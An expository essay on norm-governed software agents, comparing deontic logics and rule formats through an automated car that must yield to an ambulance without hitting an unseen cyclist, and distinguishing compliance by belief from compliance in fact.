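# Norm-governed agents: acting on a belief that something is permitted, and acting lawfully in fact

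## Norms, beliefs and two ways of judging an act

A norm-governed agent is a software agent or robot that considers rules when deciding what to do and can break them. Researchers in computer science, logic and law have worked on such agents since at least the early 1990s. The agent acts on what it believes about its surroundings and the rules, but for most rules, whether it has complied depends on the actual circumstances. An agent can therefore break a rule by doing something it believes is permitted.

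*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) describes an automated car with an emergency vehicle coming up behind it. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief", and deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission.) One rule requires the car to move right and let the vehicle pass. Another forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there. The car has both rules stored and has correctly detected the emergency vehicle, but it cannot see whether there is a cyclist on its right. Moving right is what the law requires if the space is empty, but it breaks the second rule if a cyclist is there. The car's rules and information are the same in both cases.

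### Terms and notation

A norm is a rule that makes an act or outcome obligatory, forbidden or permitted for some agent, often only under certain conditions. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) use a dictionary definition, "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group", which covers social rules as well as legal ones.

Let r stand for "the car moves right", e for "an emergency vehicle is approaching" and c for "a cyclist is on the right". Then O r means that moving right is obligatory, F r that it is forbidden and P r that it is permitted. In Chellas's Minimal Deontic Logic, the system from which Engesser and Ciabattoni start, only O is basic. F r abbreviates O ¬r (the sign ¬ means "not"), and P r abbreviates ¬F r, so an act is permitted if it is not forbidden. This corresponds to weak permission, where no known norm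 forbids the act. Strong permission requires a norm that expressly allows it.

Both of the car's rules are conditional norms. O(r|e) means "moving right is obligatory if an emergency vehicle approaches", and F(r|c) means "moving right is forbidden if a cyclist is there". A conditional norm takes effect when its condition holds, so O(r|e) together with e yields O r. If e and c are both true, O r and F r both apply, and the car will break one of them whatever it does. Engesser and Ciabattoni chose a logic in which such a pair is a dilemma and not a contradiction, because an autonomous system must still make decisions when its norms conflict.

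B c means that the agent believes c. Here, an agent believes whatever follows from the information it stores and reasons from, which implies no inner life. M c is weaker and means that the agent does not believe c is false. Engesser and Ciabattoni print M as a B with a hat. The car in the example believes neither c nor ¬c, so M c and M ¬c both hold. In this logic, an agent's beliefs are consistent with one another but need not be true. For example, the car may believe ¬c while a cyclist is riding beside it.

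Under Engesser and Ciabattoni's definition, an agent violates F(r|c) when that norm exists and both c and r are true. The formula does not contain B, but it can be evaluated against either the actual world or the agent's picture of it. An act complies in fact if it violates no norm that actually holds, given the actual circumstances. It complies by belief if it would violate no norm in a world where the facts and the norms were as the agent believes. Where the agent's beliefs leave something open, as the car's leave c open, Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case that those beliefs allow. They argue that the best case would be unrealistic and that an average would presuppose that the open possibilities are equally likely. By that standard, a car that moves right without knowing about the cyclist does not comply even by belief.

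### Why the agent must be able to break the rule

Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems, in which several agents share an environment), credit Jones and Sergot with distinguishing regimentation from regulation. A system regiments its agents when it makes a violation impossible. It regulates them when they could commit the violation but choose not to, typically because a sanction would follow. Noriega and colleagues remark that a constraint nobody can break looks less like a norm than like the conservation of energy. In their example, a bank's software can keep every account from going below zero, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than he has. A computer system can regiment what it represents and controls, but it can only regulate what happens outside it.

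Suppose an engineer fits an interlock that blocks the steering whenever the sensors report a cyclist on the right. The car can then no longer move right when it believes a cyclist is there, so it cannot break the norm F(r|B c). It can still break F(r|c), which forbids moving right when a cyclist is actually there, because the interlock depends on the same sensors as the rest of the car and fails wherever they fail. The engineer could guarantee F(r|c) by blocking every move to the right, but the car would then breach O(r|e) whenever an ambulance came up behind.

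*Governing Governance* (2017) raises two general objections to regimentation. Regimentation presupposes that somebody can build the barrier, and it allows no exceptions, such as for a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. The alternative is to add norms that punish a breach, and further norms that punish a breach of those. For example, if a passenger without a ticket refuses to pay the fine, the guard puts him off the train. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) similarly treats sanctions as fines, which take some of the violator's resources but leave it its autonomy.

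An agent is norm-governed only if it can break the rules. If it cannot break a rule, it has nothing to decide about that rule and no need to represent it, and its beliefs about what is permitted make no difference to what it does. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen therefore call norms soft constraints and include in their definition that agents can decide whether to follow them. Singh (2025) states the same requirement in the lecture slides *Norms and Organizations*: "Must be violable!" The norm-aware agents in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) deliberate on their goals, the norms and the sanctions together, and may break a norm and accept the penalty.

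Regimentation is not always a mistake. Noriega and colleagues expect online markets and hospital information systems to mix the two, for reasons such as efficiency and liability. But regimentation does not solve the car's problem.

### Belief against fact

An agent may believe an act permitted or forbidden, and the act may in fact be either. Parking supplies an example for each combination.

| | Permitted in fact | Forbidden in fact |
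|---|---|---|
| **Believed permitted** | A driver reads the sign correctly and parks in a public bay. | A driver parks in a residents' bay whose sign is under snow. |
| **Believed forbidden** | A driver parks in what she takes for a residents' bay; the council lifted the restriction last week. | A driver parks in a residents' bay, knowing what it is, because he will only be two minutes. |

A traffic warden can tell the columns apart by seeing where the cars are parked. The rows are much harder to tell apart, because the two drivers in the right-hand column parked in the same kind of place and differ only in what they believed.

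The driver at the bottom left breaks no rule, though she was willing to. A more law-abiding driver with the same false belief would have driven on and lost a parking space. This sort of error can have worse consequences for the car. If it wrongly believes that a cyclist is there and stays where it is, it breaks O(r|e) without protecting anyone and holds up the ambulance behind it, so caution does not guarantee compliance in fact.

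The main problem for a designer is an agent that believes an act is permitted when it is not. Its rule-following machinery has worked as designed, so a test that compares the agent's acts with its own beliefs will not detect the violation.

### How an agent comes to be wrong

The simplest way for an agent to act unlawfully while believing its act is permitted is through a mistake of fact, a false belief about the circumstances. Suppose a car's image recognition classifies a cyclist as a signpost, so the car believes ¬c, that no cyclist is there. The car reasons correctly from that belief. Its rule base contains F(r|c), which forbids moving right if a cyclist is there, but it takes c to be false and so finds no prohibition on moving right.

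A car with no belief about the cyclist is harder to classify. If it believes F(r|c) and cannot rule out c, it cannot rule out F r either. It therefore lacks the belief that moving right is forbidden, but it also does not believe that moving right is permitted. Whether it ends up in the top right of the table depends on how its designers handled missing information. If the planning software checks only whether the list of detected objects contains a cyclist, it treats an empty list as permission to move right, quite possibly without anyone having decided that "not known to be forbidden" should count as "permitted".

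An agent can also be right about the facts but make a mistake of law, which is a false belief about a norm's content, whether it is in force or whom it applies to. The term here also covers mistakes about social norms. For example, a car may detect the cyclist but run on a rule base from a country without the cyclist rule. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, if the norm exists and its condition holds, moving right is forbidden, but it does not follow that the car believes so unless it also believes the norm.

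An agent can also make errors of classification. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a delivery robot reaches the gate. The robot may have an accurate description of itself and the exact wording of the ban, and still get wrong whether it is a "vehicle". Similarly, a better camera would not settle whether a woman pushing her bicycle along the kerb is a "cyclist". Constitutive or "counts-as" norms govern this step by fixing what counts as what for the purposes of a set of rules. Boella, van der Torre and Villata (2009), in *Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks*, recognise a separate class of excuse for such errors, and suggest that these excuses do less to preserve other agents' trust than excuses based on norms.

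A lawyer might treat misclassification as a mistake of law, since the error concerns what a legal term covers. Someone building the agent has reason to treat it separately, because it needs a different fix. A false reading calls for a better sensor or another look, a missing belief calls for a policy on what to do when the agent does not know, and ignorance of the norm calls for an up-to-date rule base. But updating the rule base does not fix misclassification if the rules never define "vehicle"; somebody has to decide the borderline cases and write the decisions down.

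### Mistakes and disobedience

A driver who parks for two minutes in a bay he knows is reserved breaks the rule intentionally. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the word "disobedience" only for intentional violations like this. They divide them into four types according to the argument the agent offers, whether it wants to be seen and its attitude to the sanction. The last row of the table below adds the mistaken car for comparison with their examples.

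| Type | Example | Argument offered | Wants to be seen? | Attitude to sanction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | No justification | No | Avoids it | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
| Norm exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Justification | Indifferent | Expects none | Breach recorded, sanction waived or reduced |
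| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts so that the platform will change its rule | Explanation of why the rule should change | Yes | Accepts it | Sanction, and a record for those who review the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds so that its owner can show he can afford the fines | None | Yes | Seeks it | Sanction, and no say in reform |
| Unintentional violation | The car moves right and a cyclist is there | Excuse | Indifferent | Avoids it | Milder response, and better information |

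Slavkovik and colleagues proposed the scheme after analysing six invented examples. They did not implement it, arguing that a toy system would have taught them little more than the analysis did. An institution following their procedure accepts an excuse only if it is relevant, fits the recorded account of events and holds up against reliable evidence. If no argument passes these checks, the breach is classed as direct disobedience. A car that moved right in good faith but kept no record of what it believed at the time would therefore be classed with the taxi that speeds to save time.

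Their account of unintentional violation, however, is too narrow to cover the car. They say it occurs when the agent did not know of a norm to consider, and they treat it as a symptom of poor transparency about which rules apply and to whom. That fits a mistake of law. The car already has the cyclist rule in its rule base, so publishing the rule more widely would not help it see the road better.

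Remedies for disobedience don't work on mistakes, for a related reason. A sanction works by changing what the agent expects to follow from a violation. An agent that believes the act is permitted expects no sanction, so doubling the fine doesn't change how it compares its options. A large enough fine might lead the agent, or its manufacturer, to check more carefully beforehand, but only if the agent already suspects it could be wrong. Rewriting the norm, which is the remedy for justified civil disobedience, doesn't help either, because the cyclist rule is already a good one. Conversely, better sensors and clearer rules wouldn't stop the taxi from speeding, because it already knows the limit and the state of the road. With better information about where the cameras are, it would probably speed more.

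One act can also involve both kinds of violation. Suppose the taxi speeds for a passenger who is pretending to be ill. It knowingly breaks the speed limit, wrongly believing that an emergency justifies doing so. If reliable evidence later shows that the passenger was well, the justification fails. Unless the institution accepts the plea as an excuse, the breach falls into the residual class, direct disobedience, even though the fault lay in a false belief about the facts.

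## Writing norms in a form an agent can use

Someone has to write the car's two rules in a notation that software can evaluate. The notation affects what the car concludes when an ambulance and a cyclist are both present. It also affects whether anyone can check the same rule against what is actually on the road as well as against the car's beliefs.

### Standard deontic logic

The usual starting point is standard deontic logic, which grew out of a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Its models consist of possible worlds, each a complete way things could be. Every world has at least one ideal world, in which everything is as it ought to be. O φ is true in a world if φ is true in all of its ideal worlds, F φ if φ is true in none of them, and P φ if φ is true in at least one. φ and ¬φ cannot both be obligatory, because there is always an ideal world and they cannot both be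 true in it. O r and F r therefore contradict each other, whereas in the weaker logic that Engesser and Ciabattoni use they only create a dilemma.

Conditional rules cause trouble because the O can go in two places. One is after the condition, as in e → O r and c → F r, where → is the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic. When an ambulance approaches, O r follows, a step that logicians call factual detachment. But O r and F r cannot both be true, so the two rules together imply that e and c are never both true. The traffic code alone would then imply that no cyclist is ever on the right when an ambulance approaches. If a car believed both rules and reasoned in this logic, it would detect the ambulance and conclude ¬c even with a cyclist there, a mistake of fact caused by its reasoning rather than its camera.

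The operator O can also go in front of the whole conditional, giving O(e → r) and O(c → ¬r). These formulas constrain only the ideal worlds, so e and c can both be true in this world without contradiction, but the car can't derive an instruction from them. Even if an ambulance is behind the car in this world, there need not be one behind it in the ideal worlds, where presumably nobody is ill. Adding O e would allow the car to derive O r (deontic detachment), but O e is not available because no traffic law requires emergencies to occur.

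Rules about what to do after a violation are harder still. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a puzzle about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. A version for the car has the same structure, with h for "the car hits the cyclist" and s for "the car stops in its lane":

1. The car must not hit the cyclist.
2. If it does not hit the cyclist, it must not stop.
3. If it hits the cyclist, it must stop.
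4. It hits the cyclist.

These sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. A good translation should preserve both features. Sentence 1 becomes O ¬h and sentence 4 becomes h, but sentences 2 and 3 can each be translated in two ways.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬h → ¬s) | h → O s | Contradiction: O ¬s and O s |
| ¬h → O ¬s | h → O s | O s, but sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
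| O(¬h → ¬s) | O(h → s) | O ¬s, and sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| ¬h → O ¬s | O(h → s) | Nothing about stopping; both sentences are redundant |

The first row is the most natural reading of the English. In every ideal world the car does not hit the cyclist, and in every ideal world where that is so it does not stop, so O ¬s holds. But the car has in fact hit the cyclist, so O s follows from sentence 3. In the third row the car has a duty to drive on after the collision.

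A programmer might settle for the second row, which at least gets the car to stop. But after a collision, ¬h → O ¬s is true there only because ¬h is false, and ¬h → O s is true for the same reason, so the logic no longer separates the correct rule from its opposite. This problem arises because the models sort worlds into ideal and not ideal, and once the car has hit someone, every world it can still reach is not ideal. Later logics rank the worlds and read O(s|h) as "in the best worlds where h is true, s is true".

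Standard deontic logic does not represent what an agent believes. It represents a violation as an obligation and its breach in the same world, such as O ¬h together with h. To represent what the car believes, a designer has to add a belief operator such as B, or evaluate the formulas in every world compatible with the car's beliefs.

### Rules in place of formulas

One way to avoid this problem is to derive violations instead of obligations. The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed reading "φ is obligatory" as "¬φ necessarily implies a violation". Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in a survey for the special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (ed. Villata, 2018), describe how programmers apply this idea using counts-as rules. In their library example, the rule {book(a), late(a)} ⇒ {viol₁} marks an overdue book as a violation, and {viol₁} ⇒ {fined} adds the fine. The car's rules become {c, r}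 ⇒ {viol₁} and {e, ¬r} ⇒ {viol₂}.

A supervising component applies these rules to the current state of the environment until they add nothing new. If e and c are both true, moving right produces viol₁ and staying put produces viol₂, so there is a violation either way but no contradiction. A rule that produces the special marker viol⊥ is regimented, meaning that the component should cancel the act's effect. The component works from its own record of the environment, so the agent's beliefs do not affect the result.

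Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, keeps the obligations but does not treat norms as statements. As Hjelmblom notes in *Norm-regulated Transition System Situations*, it treats a conditional norm as an ordered pair with no truth value. The car's rules become (e, r) and (c, ¬r). In the simplest version, a program takes a set of facts as input and adds everything that follows from them. It then finds every pair whose first member is in the expanded set, and outputs the second members with their consequences. Input e gives r and input c gives ¬r, but nothing about cyclists follows from the pairs, because they are not statements.

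If the input contains both e and c, the output contains both r and ¬r, and since everything follows from a contradiction, every act becomes obligatory. Makinson and van der Torre avoid this by finding the largest sets of pairs whose output stays consistent. Here there are two, one containing the ambulance rule and the other the cyclist rule. A cautious program keeps only what the two outputs have in common, which leaves the car with no instruction. A bolder program picks one of the two sets. Somebody has to specify which rule has priority before the program can give a definite answer.

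This approach handles the collision example well. The rules are (⊤, ¬h), (¬h, ¬s) and (h, s), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. Given input h, the first rule yields ¬h and the third yields s. The second does not apply because ¬h is not in the input. So the car ought not to have hit the cyclist and ought now to stop. The violation appears as an output, ¬h, that contradicts the input. A programmer can also require the output to be consistent with the input, which removes ¬h and leaves s, the only obligation the car can still meet.

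The same pairs yield the obligations that hold when the input is the facts, and the obligations the car takes to hold when the input is its beliefs. This makes it easy to compare the two kinds of compliance, but a car that believes there is no cyclist and a car that doesn't know whether there is one both lack c in their input, so both get r. The case where the car merely cannot rule out a cyclist, M c, needs a separate check.

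### Exceptions and priorities

Defeasible logic has rules that hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. In this logic, the car's rules are e ⇒ₒ r and c ⇒ₒ ¬r, where the "o" marks the conclusion as an obligation. A program accepts a conclusion if some applicable rule supports it and stronger rules defeat every applicable rule against it. If an ambulance and a cyclist are both present and neither rule is ranked above the other, the program accepts neither obligation. This reasoning is cautious, but it can lead to a reckless act, because software that treats "no prohibition derived" as weak permission would then let the car move right.

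Lawyers often settle such conflicts by letting the more specific rule defeat the general one. That doesn't work here because a cyclist can be present without an ambulance, and an ambulance without a cyclist, so neither condition is a special case of the other. The author of the rulebook must either rank the cyclist rule higher or add a third rule, e ∧ c ⇒ₒ ¬r, whose condition is more specific than e.

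After that change, the car's only obligation is to stay out of the cyclist's way, so it violates no rule by staying put. Under the counts-as rules above, the same act still produced viol₂. The two formats therefore differ on whether a car commits an offence when it holds up an ambulance to spare a cyclist. The defeasible version is right if the law makes an exception to the ambulance rule, but wrong if the law keeps the duty and excuses the driver afterwards. An engineer cannot tell which of these the law does by looking at the software.

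Strong permissions also fit this format. In one of the survey's examples, an explicit permission overrides a general prohibition on using protected personal data. Rules that apply after a violation are written as chains. For example, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days; failing that, he must pay it with 5 percent interest within 15 days; failing that, with 10 percent interest within a month. The symbol ⊗ stands for "failing that", so the collision rule becomes ⇒ₒ ¬h ⊗ s. The second duty begins when the car breaks the first.

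BOID, an agent architecture named for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, represents all four as defeasible rules. The survey describes a BOID agent that intends to go to a conference and is obliged to book a room that is cheap and also one that is near the site. Another rule represents its belief that no room is both. The program applies the rules in a fixed order and builds a largest consistent set of goals, so it drops one of the two obligations. If a cheap hotel has since opened next door to the site, the agent's belief is out of date, and it breaks a norm it could have kept even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

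### Records with deadlines and sanctions

None of the notations so far says by when the car must move. Many implemented systems therefore store each norm as a record with four fields: the activating condition, the required or forbidden state, a deadline and a sanction. In the notation of the survey in Villata's special issue, an obligation is (cond, O(φ), d, san). I.e. once cond becomes true, the agent must bring about φ before d becomes true, or the sanction follows. The car's rules could look like this:

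- (e, O(r), b, fine₁), where b means "the ambulance has caught up with the car"
- (c, F(r), ¬c, fine₂), whose deadline is the moment the cyclist is no longer there

A violation is a property of a run, the sequence of states the system passes through. To decide whether a state violates the first record, a program checks that b is true and r is false. It then checks that e is true now, or was true in some earlier state with neither r nor b true between then and now. For the second, it checks that r is true and the deadline has not arrived, and looks back at the condition in a corresponding way. Later states never matter, but the present state alone may not be enough, because two runs can reach the same state through different earlier states, and the ambulance may have appeared in only one of them.

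Once a norm's condition is met, the norm stays in force until the agent obeys or violates it, even if the condition stops being true. Suppose the ambulance turns into a side street. The deadline b never arrives, so the car commits no violation, but the obligation remains open, and a car that tries to meet its obligations would still pull over for an ambulance that has gone. Whoever writes the record has to foresee this and either add "or the ambulance has turned off" to the norm's content or give the norm a separate way to end.

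The deadline field can cause a worse error. In *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, Alechina and colleagues give prohibitions that never expire the deadline ⊥, which is never true. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* gives a permanent speed limit the deadline ⊤, which is always true. If a programmer copies the second record into a system that follows the survey's definition, the deadline has already arrived in every state, so no speed can violate the limit.

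*Reasoning about Norms Revision* also shows how changing one field changes the set of violating runs. In its example, a 10 km road has a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The designer wants no car to stay on the road longer than 35 minutes, but a car that obeys the limit takes at least 40. The designer can restrict the condition to heavy traffic, raise the limit to 20 km/h, or end the prohibition halfway along the road. Each change makes fewer runs count as violations. Cutting the fine to €5 does not change which runs are violations, but it makes drivers more willing to violate the norm.

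*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses a variant in which actions replace states. Its agent plans the response to an earthquake under two norms. For 3 time units after detecting shocks, it must not build a shelter (the penalty for violation is 5). Within 2 time units of detecting poison, it must stop distributing water (the penalty is 10). The agent weighs these penalties against the value of its goals, 25 for running a hospital and 18 for a survivors' camp, and may choose a plan that breaks a norm.

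The first of those norms takes effect when the agent performs an action called "detectShock". If the ground shakes and the agent does not notice, the prohibition does not apply, so the agent cannot violate it. Because the trigger is an action, the rule covers detecting earthquakes rather than earthquakes themselves, which may or may not be what its author intended.

A rule that does not fit the four fields may still be expressible in a temporal logic, whose formulas can describe whole runs. The survey defends this approach against a claim that such logics cannot express real-life norms. The disputed example is a privacy code with three provisions. The first forbids collecting personal information without a court's authorisation. The second says that destroying illegally collected information before accessing it makes up for the breach. The third forbids collecting medical information unless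 collecting personal information is permitted.

The critics had translated "permitted" as "will eventually happen", so their formulas accepted a run in which someone collects both kinds of information without authorisation and later destroys the personal information, although nothing excuses collecting the medical information. Alechina, Dastani and Logan instead describe the violating runs. A run violates the code if, at some moment without authorisation, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information that is never destroyed afterwards. This formula correctly classifies the disputed run as a violation. Their reply seems right, and it gives a good working habit of writing down which runs are violations rather than looking for a temporal word that means "permitted".

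### Norms for a system and norms for its members

All these records concern one car. Robert Craven and Marek Sergot developed a format for judging a whole system and each agent in it separately. It is based on a labelled transition system, which has a set of states, a set of events, and transitions that each lead from one state to another through an event. A run is a path through these transitions. In their language nC+, as Hjelmblom summarises it, a state permission law marks kinds of states as acceptable or not, and an action permission law does the same for transitions from certain states. For the car, moving right from a state with a cyclist is an unacceptable transition, and so is staying put with an ambulance behind it.

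Several agents may act in a single transition, so Craven and Sergot pick out each agent's part, which they call the agent's strand, and can judge it separately. The marks for the system can differ from those for its members. For example, suppose two cars are at opposite ends of a stretch of road too narrow for both, a situation that also appears in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*. Each car has one norm, which forbids it to enter the narrow stretch while another car is there. The system's own norm is that two cars must never be there together.

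| What the cars do | First car's part | Second car's part | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first enters | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Only the second enters | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Both enter at once | Acceptable | Acceptable | Violation |
| Both wait | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

In the third row, the stretch was empty when each car entered, so both obeyed their norm, and now they are bonnet to bonnet. The fault is in the norms the designers gave them, since neither car was wrong about anything. Better sensors would have helped only if they could also have shown what the other car was about to do.

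*Reasoning about Norms Revision* has a norm that decides which car goes first when cars are at both ends. The first must move and the second must wait, or the second is fined €10,000. This prevents the collision if both comply. But the norm is recorded as a single obligation, "the first moves and the second waits", and only the second car is fined when it is violated. If the first car stalls, the second is fined even if it waits. Recording compliance separately for each part would show that the second car had done its part.

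Craven and Sergot also distinguish "sub-standard" behaviour from "unavoidably non-compliant" behaviour. The original car, with an ambulance behind it and a cyclist on its right, is a plausible example of the second, because each of its options breaks a rule.

Hjelmblom's own scheme helps identify what a rule about movement forbids. For any condition, a transition can keep it true, make it true, make it false or keep it false. There are 16 ways to forbid some, all or none of these four. Hjelmblom rejects 7 because they would forbid every possible event in some state, and so could not guide anyone. Of the remaining 9, one forbids nothing. Take the condition "the car is in the right-hand lane". The cyclist rule, as written, forbids making it true while a cyclist is there. A car already in that lane when a cyclist draws alongside does not break the rule by staying, unless the rule also forbids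 keeping the condition true. "Do not move right" does not specify whether staying is forbidden, and if nobody considers the question, the programmer will decide it unintentionally.

These systems don't represent beliefs unless a designer adds them. Two states that differ only in whether a cyclist is present may look identical to the car. Moving right is unacceptable only when the cyclist is there, so a norm that the car can apply has to refer to something it can detect, such as "do not move right unless the camera shows a clear lane". If the camera fails and shows a clear lane when a cyclist is there, the car can move right and comply with its own norm while the system enters an unacceptable state. A false belief is therefore another reason a system can violate its norms even though every member complies.

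### Norms inside a belief-desire-intention agent

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store a model of the world (beliefs), possible objectives (desires) and the courses of action they have committed to (intentions). They choose plans from a library based on their current beliefs. Two norm-aware versions of this architecture put the agent's beliefs in different places.

In N-2APL, the programming language that Alechina and colleagues designed, an organisation outside the agents decides which norms apply to each agent. It watches the environment, works out which norms have come into force, and sends them to the agents concerned. For example, when a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer, the organisation sends the reviewer an obligation to return the review before the notification date, with blacklisting as the sanction. The agent adopts the obligation as a goal with a deadline. The goal's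 priority depends on how much the agent wants to avoid the sanction.

The agent uses its beliefs to choose a plan. Each planning rule has a goal, a belief that must hold, a plan and the time the plan takes. The agent then compares the plan's listed effects with its prohibitions. If the effects include a forbidden state, and avoiding the sanction for it matters at least as much as achieving the goal, the agent drops the plan. It never adds priorities up, so one important goal outweighs any number of less important ones. This restriction is meant to keep scheduling fast. Finding the best possible schedule is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed can become unmanageable as plans accumulate, whereas N-2APL's scheduler needs time proportional to the square of the number of plans.

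Its prohibitions have no deadlines because, as Alechina and colleagues prove, real-time deadlines on prohibitions would make the agent's deliberation intractable. This is a problem for the cyclist rule, because if the organisation tells the car not to move right, the message doesn't indicate that the ban ends when the cyclist has gone.

The other architecture, ν-BDI, lets the agent activate norms itself. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues give each norm an activation condition and an expiration condition, and the agent checks both against its belief base. If the activation condition follows from its beliefs and the expiration condition does not, the agent adds a specific instance of the norm. It removes the instance when its beliefs imply that the norm has expired. This handles the case of the ambulance in the side street, provided the agent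 notices that the ambulance has gone.

Their example is a flood. The agent must isolate area 1, evacuate the people there to another area and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuation to an unsafe area, and another requires the services to come from an area numbered 2 to 4. The agent simulates the six ways to fill in its plan and finds that isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which rules out the three plans that evacuate people there. Two of the others bring the services from area 5, which is too far away. Only the plan to evacuate people to area 3 and send the services from area 4 satisfies both norms.

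The simulation relies on the agent's beliefs about what its actions do, and Meneguzzi and colleagues assume that actions always succeed. They also define compliance over the sequence of belief bases the agent passes through. An agent violates a ban on an action if the ban is active in one belief base and the agent performs the action next. Compliance in ν-BDI is therefore measured against the agent's beliefs, which is different from an organisation counting violations in the actual run.

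### One run, two verdicts

Suppose the car is a ν-BDI agent whose camera misidentifies the cyclist as a signpost, and an organisation with a working roadside camera applies the deadline records to the actual run.

| Moment | On the road | In the car's beliefs | Norms according to the car | Norms according to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | Clear | None | None |
| 1 | Ambulance behind, cyclist on the right | Ambulance behind, signpost on the right | Must move right | Must move right; must not move right |
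| 2 | The car has moved into the cyclist's path | The car has moved right | Obligation fulfilled | Obligation fulfilled, prohibition violated |
| 3 | The car is still beside the cyclist | Cyclist on the right | Prohibition now active | Violation already recorded |

By moment 2 the car has been fined, but its own record shows no violation. Its camera recognises the cyclist only at moment 3, and the record stays unchanged. Under the definition, a violation is a forbidden action that follows the norm's activation, and the ban on moving right became active in the belief base only after the car had moved. Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may violate a norm "unwittingly", and make the agent responsible for complying once it becomes aware that the norm is active.

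The result would be different if the norm prohibited a state, such as being in the lane beside a cyclist. The prohibition would become active at moment 3. If the car still believed at the next moment that it was in that lane, it would record the violation late instead of missing it.

An N-2APL car could avoid the accident without seeing the cyclist. The organisation would send it the prohibition at moment 1, and the car would find "moves right" among the effects of its plan. If it ranked the cyclist fine at least as high as the ambulance fine, it would not move right. But this depends on the organisation's camera, and the car can still be wrong about the effects of its own actions. If the road is icy and the plan "brake gently" does not list sliding to the right among its effects, the car will find no conflict with the prohibition, brake gently and slide into the cyclist.

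### Choosing a format

| Format | The cyclist rule | Where beliefs enter | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | c → F r, or O(c → ¬r) | Nowhere, unless the designer adds them | An obligation and its breach in one world |
| Counts-as rules | {c, r} ⇒ {viol₁} | Nowhere | A marker in the recorded state of the environment |
| Input/output logic | (c, ¬r) | In the input, if the designer puts them there | An output that the input contradicts |
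| Defeasible logic | c ⇒ₒ ¬r, ranked above e ⇒ₒ r | In the facts to which the rules apply | An act against an undefeated obligation |
| Deadline records | (c, F(r), ¬c, fine₂) | Nowhere in the record; in N-2APL, in the choice of plan | A pattern in the actual run |
| Transition systems | Moving right is unacceptable where c is true | Nowhere, unless the designer adds them | An unacceptable state or transition |
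| ν-BDI norms | A ban that starts with "cyclist" and ends with "clear" | In starting and ending the norm, and in judging compliance | A banned act after the agent's beliefs activated the ban |

Standard deontic logic is a poor choice for the car, since much of a traffic code consists of conditions and of duties after an accident. Defeasible rules suit a code full of exceptions, and a lawyer can check them against the statute without learning modal logic. Duties with time limits require records. A transition system is worth the work when several agents share a road or a warehouse, because it can show before deployment that their individual norms do not together make the system safe. According to the survey in Villata's special issue, more expressive norms generally take more computing time to verify, so there is no reason to write the parking rules in temporal logic if counts-as rules are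 enough.

An agent that must both act on its norms and answer for its acts should probably have a single set of norm records, with conditions that refer to the facts, and two programs to evaluate them. One program runs inside the agent on its beliefs, and the other runs outside on the best available account of what happened. Because both use the same records, a difference between their verdicts points to a difference between belief and fact. If the rules were written separately for each program, the difference could just as well come from a drafting error.

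The agent's program also needs a value for "unknown", so that it does not treat a missing c as ¬c. Before adopting any of these formats, it is worth testing the two rules by hand on five small cases: ambulance only, cyclist only, both, cyclist unknown, and the moment after a collision. This takes about ten minutes and shows that standard deontic logic fails on the third and fifth cases.

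## Deciding whether a rule refers to facts or to beliefs

Before writing the cyclist rule in any of these formats, a designer has to decide what its condition refers to. On the ordinary reading, "do not move right if a cyclist is there" is triggered by the cyclist's presence. But the car can act only on what it believes about the cyclist, so the designer may prefer a rule triggered by that belief.

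### Three versions of the cyclist rule

The norm F(r|c) forbids the car from moving right if a cyclist is there. F(r|B c) forbids it if the car believes a cyclist is there, and F(r|M c) forbids it if the car cannot rule one out. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic can express all three because it allows beliefs in the condition of a norm.

| On the right | The car's belief | F(r\|c) | F(r\|B c) | F(r\|M c) |
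|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist | A cyclist | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A cyclist | Nobody | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| A cyclist | Undecided | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
| Nobody | A cyclist | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Nobody | Nobody | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Nobody | Undecided | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden |

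The versions agree whenever the car's belief is correct, so a designer who tests the car only with working sensors won't find out which one she has written.

In the second row, the car is sure that the lane is clear, but a cyclist is in it. Only F(r|c) forbids the move. Any rule that depends only on beliefs must treat this row the same as the fifth, where the car has the same beliefs but the lane really is clear.

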